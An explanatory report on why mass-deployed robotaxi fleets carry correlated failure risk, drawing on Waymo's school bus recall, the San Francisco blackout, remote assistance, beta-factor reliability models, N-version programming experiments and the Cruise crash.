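# Mass-deployed AI systems with dangerous flaws and no malicious intent: the case of autonomous vehicle fleets

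## What is the risk, and how does a robotaxi fleet work?

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped mid-ride in the streets (Fortune, 2025). According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), many of the cars asked human staff for confirmation within a short time, and the backlog delayed the answers.

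Nobody had attacked the cars, and their software wasn't designed to block roads. The event belongs to a class of AI accidents in which a system with no hostile goal has a flaw, and its operator deploys it so widely that the flaw becomes a public danger. A car that hesitates at a dark junction annoys the drivers behind it, but when a fleet does this all over a city, it can hold up fire engines. "Fleet" here means all the vehicles that run one operator's driving software and depend on its support systems. Robotaxi fleets are a well-documented example because they fail on public streets and US law requires their operators to report safety defects.

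Before large fleets existed, Arnold and Toner (2021) imagined such a case in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. A company teaches its driverless taxis to brake whenever they detect a human face close to the windshield. Engineers step in front of moving cars on a test track, the cars stop, and the company sends the new software to every taxi on the road. City buses in several places are carrying advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour. The taxis mistake the printed face for a pedestrian and brake sharply near the buses, which quickly causes thousands of collisions. The test missed this problem because the track had no posters on it. Arnold and Toner class this as a failure of robustness, meaning that a system malfunctions when it receives abnormal or unexpected input.

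### Accidents, misuse and AI with goals of its own

A later CSET study, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), separates such accidents from other kinds of harm by whether anyone meant harm. Hoffmann developed the study's categories from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of harmful events involving AI, and then checked the categories against a random sample of 200.

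Three of the six mechanisms of harm are intentional: harm by design, where the developer builds a system to hurt someone; misuse, where a user uses an ordinary system to cause harm; and attacks, where an outsider interferes with a system that its developer and user meant to be harmless. The other three are unintentional: AI failures (errors, malfunctions, declining performance and bias); failures of human oversight; and what Hoffmann calls integration harm, where the system works as intended but does damage because its operator has put it in an unsuitable setting. AI failure is the most prominent of the six in the database, but the database relies on journalism, so it probably under-represents the less spectacular mechanisms.

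In this scheme, only people have intent. It has no category for an AI that pursues its own goals against its operators' wishes, which is the subject of much of the AI safety literature. A robotaxi has an objective in a limited sense, since its software scores possible manoeuvres and selects the best one. But that objective covers only the trip, and blocking a junction does not serve it. Harm also does not require a very capable system. Hoffmann found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capabilities.

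The boundaries between these categories are not always firm. In San Francisco the cars followed a confirmation procedure that Waymo had introduced during its early deployment, so the delays look more like integration harm than a malfunction. Hoffmann also treats intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle. If a fleet operator learns of a defect and keeps the cars running, any resulting harm is no longer purely an accident, because the operator chose to continue.

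### Three kinds of flaw

People use the word "vulnerability" for several different things, and the differences affect who can find a flaw and how to fix it.

A latent defect is a flaw present in every copy of the software that shows only when a certain situation arises. In 2025, for example, Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus would in certain circumstances move off again while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the US regulator of vehicle safety.)

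A shared dependency is something that many vehicles need at once, such as a mobile network, a cloud service or the staff who fell behind in San Francisco. It can fail even when every car is working properly.

An exploitable weakness is a flaw that an outsider can trigger on purpose. Hoffmann mentions experiments on Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, which showed that an attacker could make the car accelerate and veer into the oncoming lane. CSET's scheme classifies attacks as intentional harm, but the weakness itself is still the developer's innocent mistake. One flaw can also be of more than one kind. For example, if an ordinary power cut can overload a queue, somebody might also overload it deliberately.

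### How the car drives itself

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, a standards body. Robotaxis are at Level 4, which means they drive without a human ready to take over, but only within an operating domain, a defined set of roads, weather conditions and other limits. The automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that does all the driving within that domain.

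The ADS repeats a cycle many times a second, beginning with sensing. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software combines the readings into a picture of the surroundings that includes the position and speed of each car, cyclist and pedestrian. It also compares fixed features with a stored map to work out exactly where the vehicle is.

The software then predicts where each nearby road user may be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with different probabilities. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step out, and the car needs a plan that is safe in both cases.

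The planning software then compares possible paths for the robotaxi itself, based on collision risk, traffic law, progress towards the destination and passenger comfort, and selects a path and a speed. The ADS turns this plan into commands to the steering, brakes and motor, and the cycle repeats with new sensor readings. Developers increasingly train a single neural network to cover several of these steps, so the steps may not be clearly separate in a real system.

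A flaw can occur at any point in this chain. The school bus defect shows why good sensors alone are not enough. The cars had stopped, so the software had evidently registered the bus, and the error came when they moved off.

### Remote assistance and the safe stop

Some situations, such as an unusual road closure, leave the software uncertain, so operators employ people to advise it from a distance. This is called remote assistance. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven US companies how their remote assistance worked. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and compared its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Aurora's staff supply information, and the truck acts on it only if the ADS can find a safe way to do so.

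Waymo gave the fullest account of the procedure in its letter to Markey. The ADS sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently proceed. A central system passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of task. The agent may answer a question or suggest a path around an obstacle. The ADS checks the suggestion against its current sensor data and can follow, delay or reject it. The exchange takes seconds on average, and the agent then returns to the pool. The ADS keeps driving during the exchange and resolves the great majority of requests itself before an answer arrives.

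Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. This small pool is presumably plenty on a normal day. Waymo spreads the agents over four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and transfers work automatically if one centre goes down.

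Tesla allows its staff to steer a robotaxi directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo's staff have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

If the connection fails, or the ADS cannot continue the trip for another reason, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition. This is a stable stopped state, ideally at the side of the road but possibly in a live traffic lane. The companies argue that this keeps a lost connection from being dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, objects that this argument assumes a car can always get off the road without guidance, which a car may fail to do when its ADS is uncertain.

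They also complained that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, so outsiders cannot judge how heavily a fleet relies on its staff. Their other complaint was that the assurance that an ADS will reject bad advice has at least one documented exception. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, sensibly concludes that the safety of the robotaxi and the remote assistant should be assessed together. For a fleet, that means assessing the number of remote assistants as well as the quality of each answer.

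### What each vehicle carries and what the fleet shares

Each robotaxi has its own sensors, computers, brakes and steering, and Waymo fits backups for some of these parts. A cracked lens or a worn brake pad affects only one vehicle. The automated driving system also runs on board, so a car does not need a network connection to avoid a cyclist.

The cars in a fleet share the rest of the system. Cars of the same generation run the same software release, so a mistake in it is present in every car's copy. The operator also supplies the maps and sets the limits of the operating domain. All the cars use the same pool of remote assistants, which they reach through mobile networks, and central services assign passengers to cars.

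The operator updates the vehicles' software over the air, through a wireless connection, so nobody has to take them to a workshop. This can be quick. Waymo released a corrected version for the school bus problem on 5 November 2025, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November, according to the federal recall summary *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025). In US law a recall is the formal notice and remedy of a safety defect, and for an ADS the remedy is usually such an update. Waymo filed its recall in December, after it had finished the repair.

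Operators can change more than the driving code in this way. After Waymo found in spring 2026 that its cars might enter flooded roads, it sent them revised maps and tighter weather limits. According to NHTSA, all affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April, while Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, an estimated 100% of which had the defect. A software fault is present in every recalled vehicle, whereas a recall over a bad batch of parts may include cars without the fault.

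### How large the fleets are

Waymo's recall filings give a rough count of its fleet. Two recalls in November 2026 each appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), nearly 50% more than the school bus recall covered a year earlier. Bloomberg estimated how many vehicles Waymo had in each of the 13 metropolitan areas it served in September, with more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens in some newer cities (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). About half of the fleet therefore operates in two areas, and a power cut or network failure in either one could affect a large part of it.

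Waymo said it was giving over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. By September it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Ride counts understate the time the cars spend on the road, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger. The fleet may also grow quickly. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a target of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027.

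The other very large operator is Apollo Go, which belongs to the Chinese technology company Baidu. It gave 3.4 million rides in the last quarter of 2025, with a peak of 300,000 in one week, according to CleanTechnica's *Apollo Go Reaches 20 Million Trips, 190 Million Fully Driverless Kilometers* (2026). The number of its cars now carrying passengers in the city of Wuhan is uncertain. A machine-written summary attached to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) lists over 1,000 vehicles there as of late 2024, but Apollo Go stopped taking paying passengers throughout Wuhan after many cars stalled there on 31 March 2026. By November some areas had resumed service, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), while local authorities described continuing road tests in one district as preparation for a phased return. Worldwide, the service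 had reached 30 cities by October.

Both fleets are tiny compared with the number of private cars with driver assistance, which can steer and brake but needs constant human supervision. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over Autopilot. A defect in such software can reach far more vehicles than any robotaxi flaw, but each car has a driver who may catch the error. The driver may also miss it or have too little time to react. Hoffmann notes that people are poor at passively watching a machine for long periods, and NHTSA's investigators found many crashes in which the system returned control to the driver less than one second before impact.

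## Why do many copies of one system carry a different risk from many separate drivers?

A robotaxi fleet could fail as often per mile as the human drivers around it and still carry a different risk. One program drives so many miles that it regularly meets situations most people never see, which affects how soon a flaw comes to light. Its failures are also correlated, because copies of a program tend to go wrong in the same way in the same situation, while separate drivers mostly make different mistakes. When a flaw does appear, it can therefore cause many vehicles to fail.

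### Exposure

Waymo says the 270 million driverless miles it had covered by June 2026 equal more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, or roughly 900,000 miles per lifetime. It has also reported driving over 4 million miles a week. That is more than four lifetimes of driving, so a situation that a person meets once in a lifetime of driving comes up about four times a week across the fleet.

The same arithmetic applies to much rarer situations. If something happens once in 100 million miles, a person has slightly less than a 1% chance of encountering it in a lifetime of driving, but the fleet encounters it about every 25 weeks. DiMauro reported that Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet. If it does, and each car drives as much as it does now, the interval falls to five weeks. Engineers therefore can't dismiss a situation just because no test driver has encountered it.

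In a fleet, the same program handles a rare situation every time it occurs, whereas the human drivers who meet it are usually different people with different habits and reactions. Exposure does not by itself make a fleet more dangerous, because human drivers as a group cover far more miles than any robotaxi operator and so meet the same rare situation more often.

### Correlation

Suppose a situation arises 100 times and human drivers mishandle it 1% of the time. On average there will be one failure, and rarely more than three or four. Now suppose a fleet's software has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes it mishandle the situation every time. The expected number of failures is still one, but the actual number will be either zero or 100.

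Real cases are less extreme. Light, speed and the positions of other cars vary between encounters, so even a defective program may cope with some of them. Human errors are not fully independent either. Ice on a bridge can make several drivers skid in one morning, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that people's errors of judgement are correlated because of shared culture, common biases and overlapping information. The difference between a fleet and a population of drivers is therefore one of degree, though probably a large one.

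The risk also depends on whether a single event can trigger the defect in many cars at once. Waymo's affected cars shared the school bus defect, but each could make the mistake only when it met a school bus in the relevant circumstances, so the failures came one at a time. A power cut reaches hundreds of cars within minutes. The operator has a chance to notice and repair a defect that causes separate failures, but may get no warning of one that a power cut triggers in many cars together.

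### How correlation changes the number of failures

A standard formula shows how much difference correlation makes. Let N be the number of vehicles and p the chance that any one of them fails on a given day. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between the failures of any two vehicles. It is 0 if the failure of one car makes the failure of another no more likely, and 1 if the cars always fail together. The variance of the number of failures, a measure of how widely that number swings around its average, is then:

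Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The part in front of the square brackets, Np(1 − p), is the variance if vehicles fail independently, with each of the N vehicles contributing p(1 − p). The part in brackets accounts for vehicles failing together. Each vehicle can fail along with any of the N − 1 others, so the formula multiplies even a small correlation by almost the size of the fleet.

With 4,000 vehicles and a correlation of only 0.01, the term in square brackets is 1 + 3,999 × 0.01, or about 41. The variance is therefore about 41 times what it would be for independent vehicles, and the standard deviation (its square root) is about 6.4 times as large. With 20,000 vehicles and the same correlation, the variance is about 201 times as large. Correlation does not affect the average number of failures, which remains Np.

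An insurer with independent customers can predict its claims more accurately as it gains customers, because individual bad luck averages out. In a correlated fleet, this improvement soon levels off, and once (N − 1)ρ is well above 1, adding vehicles hardly reduces the uncertainty relative to the average.

Failures can do more harm when they happen together than when they happen separately. If forty cars stop on the same evening, they can close a district to ambulances, while the same stops spread over forty days would cause only small delays. A city therefore has reason to look beyond a fleet's average harm, because the fleet's tail risk, meaning the risk from rare events whose harm is far above the average, can be serious even if the average is good.

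### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers dealt with this problem long before robotaxis, in nuclear plants and other systems with several copies of a safety device. They call it common-cause failure, when one cause makes several units fail together. *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, distinguishes the root cause, which explains why a unit failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the same thing happened to several units. It lists typical coupling factors, including the same design, hardware, software, procedures, maintenance staff, environment and location. Cars in a robotaxi fleet share most of these, while separate drivers share little on the list besides the roads and the weather.

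The most common way to put numbers on such failures is the beta-factor model. It splits a unit's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a part due to a shared cause:

λ = λ(independent) + λ(common)

β = λ(common) / λ

Beta is thus the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a cause striking every unit at once.

An example with assumed numbers, not estimates for any real fleet, shows why a small beta matters. A fleet of 4,000 vehicles, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, averages 0.4 failures a day. If the vehicles fail independently, about two days in three pass without a failure, and a day with five or more failures comes about once in 45 years.

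Now suppose that 1% of each vehicle's 1-in-10,000 daily chance of failure comes from a cause that makes the whole fleet fail at once. That cause has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on any given day. Each vehicle is as reliable as before, and the fleet still averages 0.4 failures a day. But the chance that all 4,000 vehicles fail on the same day at some point in a year is now 365 in a million, or about 1 in 2,700. If the common cause accounts for 10% of each vehicle's failure chance, that rises to about 1 in 270.

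| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Expected failures per day | Variance of daily failures | Yearly chance that all 4,000 fail on one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Practically zero |
| 1% | 0.4 | 16.4 | About 1 in 2,700 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 160 | About 1 in 270 |

The variance at a beta of 1% is again 41 times the independent value, because ρ and β are almost equal in this model when failures are rare. But fleets with nearly the same variance can have very different bad days. A fleet in which 41 cars failed together about every 100 days, with no failures in between, would have the same average and nearly the same variance as the fleet in the 1% row. It would be a recurring nuisance to its city, whereas the fleet in the 1% row would carry a very small chance of a disaster.

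As Rausand points out, the model assumes that a cause affects either one unit or all of them. It therefore cannot represent the San Francisco power cut, which affected that city's cars but not the rest of the fleet. A realistic calculation would need events of several sizes. Rausand also criticizes the model for holding the total failure rate constant. Under that assumption, removing a common cause only converts shared failures into independent ones, when in practice the operator would also have fewer failures.

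IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, derives beta from a checklist of about 40 questions. According to Rausand, the results range from 0.5% to 5% for the computers that process safety signals and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for the devices, such as valves, that carry out the response. The example's 1% and 10% are therefore within the range that engineers use. But the checklist is for redundant equipment in an industrial plant, and a robotaxi fleet would presumably do well on physical separation and badly on diversity of design. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to software failures in digital control systems. Those failures are closer to a fleet's, although such systems face a far narrower range of situations than a car in traffic.

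Experience on the road does little to help estimate beta. Even if beta were 10%, the fleet in the example would have about a 98% chance of going five years without a whole-fleet failure, so a good crash record over those years would look almost the same as if beta were zero.

### Do different programs fail independently?

If identical copies are the problem, one remedy is to use different programs, as software engineers do in N-version programming. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will hardly ever be wrong on the same input.

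Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that condition. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

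Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such cases if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so the overlaps were not due to students at one university learning the same bad habits.

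Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but can fail in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, handled the case where the angle between them is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

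Eckhardt and Lee's theoretical explanation for such results is that some inputs are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out this explanation and applies it to AI systems that write and check software. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, any program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and no program fails on the others. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or once in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often as the once in a million we would get by multiplying their failure rates. This can happen even if the programmers didn't copy from each other or train together.

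Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment using AI systems instead of students to write the programs. They combined five agent tools and 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 attempts at the same interceptor program. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

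That excess, a factor of 3.7, is smaller than the tenfold excess among the students' programs. This does not show that the agents were more independent, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times, which greatly raises the number of overlaps expected by chance. Among the 13 programs in Pascal, joint failures occurred in 419 cases, where independence implied fewer than three.

Changing the tool or the language often made no difference. Of the programs that failed, many did so on exactly the same cases as a program from another tool. The most frequent error was in finding the smallest circle that can enclose three points. Many of the programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

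Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the groups averaged 131 failures in a million cases, compared with 387 for single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, so voting prevented most of the failures that the one very poor program could have caused. However, 27 of the single programs never failed, so voting would have been unnecessary for anyone who knew in advance which ones they were.

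Both experiments used one small, precisely specified task, and a driving system is vastly larger. Still, they suggest how to think about a city with two robotaxi companies. If the companies' software differs, a defect in one company's code will usually leave the other's cars running, so the diversity is a useful safeguard. But both companies' cars may have trouble with the same dark junction, simply because it is a hard case. Cars in a single fleet that run the same release lack even this limited diversity.

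### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers on automated decisions have studied a similar problem called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan studied many decision-makers using one algorithm, for example to screen job applicants. If two employers judge applicants separately, one may spot a good candidate whom the other has underrated. If they share an algorithm, both make the same errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the method each employer would otherwise use. This can happen without any sudden shock.

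Bommasani and colleagues studied who suffers from the errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes their measure, "outcome homogenization", as the extent to which systems with shared components reject the same people. Similarly, if a fleet's software often failed to recognise a certain type of pedestrian, those pedestrians would be at greater risk from every car in the fleet, whereas human drivers differ in what they fail to notice.

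AI systems from different suppliers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the models behind chatbots and found that they often chose the same wrong answer, with the more accurate models agreeing more. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a link between them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Neither study tested driving software, but developers who collect similar data and train similar networks might run into the same problem.

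Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom helped to start the debate, now think that critics have exaggerated the danger of relying on one algorithm. Their main argument is that if there are 90 jobs for 100 people, ten will be excluded whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. This works for hiring, which is their subject, but not for roads, because the number of crashes or blocked junctions isn't fixed in advance. Another of their arguments applies better to roads. When one algorithm makes all the decisions, investigators can trace a bad pattern to its source more easily than when it emerges from many different systems.

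### One correction reaches every copy

Shared software also has a large advantage over separate drivers. Once engineers know how to fix a mistake, they can remove it from every car, as Waymo did within twelve days in the school bus case. A driver-education campaign can't match that, because some people never hear the message, others ignore or forget it, and new drivers who haven't learned it start driving every year.

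This advantage grows with exposure, because a fleet that meets a rare situation four times a week soon gives its engineers examples to study. Suppose the software always mishandles the situation, and the operator takes six weeks to notice the problem and correct every car. The fleet will fail 24 times and then stop failing, if the correction works. Human drivers who covered the same miles and mishandled one encounter in ten would take 60 weeks to reach 24 failures, but they would keep failing at the same rate afterward. These numbers are again invented, and they leave out how bad each failure is. If all 24 failures are fatal crashes, few people will accept them as a way to learn about the flaw.

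The advantage of fleet-wide correction also depends on failures arriving one at a time, so that the early ones serve as a warning. If a common cause makes the whole fleet fail on the same day, the correction comes too late to prevent those failures. An operator that can correct thousands of cars in twelve days can also introduce a new defect into all of them in the same time.

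## How does one software defect reach every vehicle?

Waymo's school bus defect came from a routine software update. No hardware had broken, and the cars had the same cameras, radar and lidar as before. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced the problem to its release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the automated driving system (ADS) predicts what other road users will do next. After that change, an older feature that had not caused this problem before began to send cars past school buses while children were getting on or off.

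### Two sensible rules in conflict

A school bus that is loading or unloading flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must generally wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back. Waymo's cars were meant to follow this rule. They also had a feature to keep them from holding up what Waymo calls priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature is reasonable, since a robotaxi that blocks a bus delays everyone on board.

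A car waiting at a school bus can be subject to both rules at once. If the bus is about to pull away and the car is in its path, the car should perhaps move, but if children are still crossing, it must stay. The right choice depends partly on what the bus will do next, and the August release had changed how the ADS predicted this. In some encounters, the ADS now calculated that it might be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on to clear the way while the red lights were still flashing.

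The priority feature was already in the software and became dangerous only in combination with the new predictions. This kind of defect is hard to find by checking one component at a time. Engineers will naturally test whether a new prediction method is more accurate, but even if it is, a few changed predictions may trigger the wrong response in another part of the system.

Waymo's remedy was to rank the two rules, so that an updated car no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo also made other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, but does not list a return to the old prediction method among them.

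### Eight weeks from first failure to last repair

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release that contains the defect |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a hotfix, an urgent correction outside its normal release schedule |
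| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars in steps |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The first known event came about a week after the broad deployment, when much of the fleet was presumably already running the new release. Waymo then took 38 days to understand the problem, write a correction and decide to send it out, but only 12 days to distribute it.

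Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect. However, it knows of no collisions related to the defect and only 12 traffic citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

A defect can be in every car and still be hard to see. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week that October, so the fleet covered roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and the end of the repair. That works out to one citation for every 1.5 million miles, more than a person drives in a lifetime. The cars must have failed somewhat more often than this, because police can cite only what somebody has recorded. The first known event, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, led to no citation.

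The federal investigation began with a single media report. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on 22 September, stopped at a school bus, and then drove around the front of it. The car passed close to children getting off on the right, turned, and continued down the bus's left side past the extended stop arm. Waymo dates its first known event to the same day but describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, so these may be two different incidents.

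NHTSA's investigators inferred from this one case and the fleet's mileage that there had very likely been others. They could do so because a failure in one car is evidence about every car that runs the same software. A video of a human driver would not have supported that inference, since one person's mistake reveals little about how other people drive.

NHTSA also pressed Waymo to treat the correction as a recall. On 24 November, the head of the agency's defect investigations emailed the company to ask whether it had developed a suitable fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to file a recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

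### Passes after the update

The school district in Austin, Texas, could observe the problem unusually well because all its buses have cameras that film passing vehicles. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's 20 November letter to Waymo, reports 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just walked in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect across all its cities, so its count leaves out at least seven of Austin's passes.

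The district complained that five of the 19 passes came after 5 November, the date of a letter in which Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. But Waymo only began to distribute the new software that day and did not reach the last car until 17 November. Some or all of the five cars may still have had the old version, so these passes do not establish that the correction failed. Still, Waymo's assurance was premature, and the district understandably lost patience and asked Waymo to stop driving at school bus times.

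Passes after 17 November are harder to explain away. The cars received their 20th citation on 1 December, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists three more passes between 11 and 19 December and one on 12 January 2026, bringing the district's total to 24. Another followed on 14 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation in January and later added a pass on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

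In November the district had reported an average of 1.5 passes a week. The reported dates show at least six passes in about eight weeks after the update, roughly half the earlier rate, although schools were on holiday for some of that time. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement". The update probably prevented some passes, but it did not prevent all of them.

A car can pass a school bus illegally for several reasons, and Waymo had corrected only one of them, while the district's cameras recorded illegal passes whatever the cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January the car stopped correctly and drove on only after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. Ranking the school bus rule above the priority feature could not have prevented that. Waymo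 and the district also jointly collected data on different light patterns and conditions, which suggests that the cars sometimes had trouble recognising the signals.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to drivers of all kinds that school year. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, acknowledged to FOX 7 Austin that Waymo's 24 were a small part of this total. But about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because its cars together meet far more school buses than any one driver does. Still, a fine may make a driver more careful, but it doesn't change how a fleet drives until engineers find the cause and correct the software.

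On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the update, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after the repair date. This could be true even if incidents had become much rarer, because the faulty release was in broad use for only nine weeks before the repair was complete, and far more time has passed since. The total number of incidents would help show whether they had become rarer, but NHTSA has kept it confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

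NHTSA had already questioned a software remedy on a much larger scale. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers paying attention while it steered. Tesla sent the cars an update with more warnings and checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query after crashes in cars that had received the update, and noted that drivers had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could easily switch it off. In October 2025 the agency opened a separate investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas, over reports that cars using the more advanced Full Self-Driving system had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. That system also requires a human driver to supervise it.

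### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Waymo reported no injuries from the school bus defect, but a rule about clearing the road had already contributed to an injury in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

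After a minor collision, a car should usually pull over, because stopping in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but after hitting a person it should stay still. Cruise's software could do either, depending on the kind of collision it detected. In this case it wrongly registered a side impact and did not keep track of the woman once she was on the ground, so it tried to pull over, as would have been reasonable after a different crash.

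Every Cruise car had the same collision software. California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars later that month, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the cars would stay still after a crash like this one. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That risk is negligible for a single driver, but a fleet with the same defect driving the four million miles a week that Waymo has reported would have such a crash every 2.5 to 25 weeks. Cruise never grew that large, because General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

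### Closed freeways

The August release had introduced a new interaction into Waymo's software, but the company's freeway failures seem to have come from a change in where the cars drove. Waymo began offering freeway rides to some customers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025 (Moran, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis to drive on US freeways for the first time*). However, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists production dates for the defective system going back to March 2022. The defect may therefore have been in the cars for years before the public freeway rides began, with few chances to appear. Extending the operating domain can expose a latent defect even if the software stays the same.

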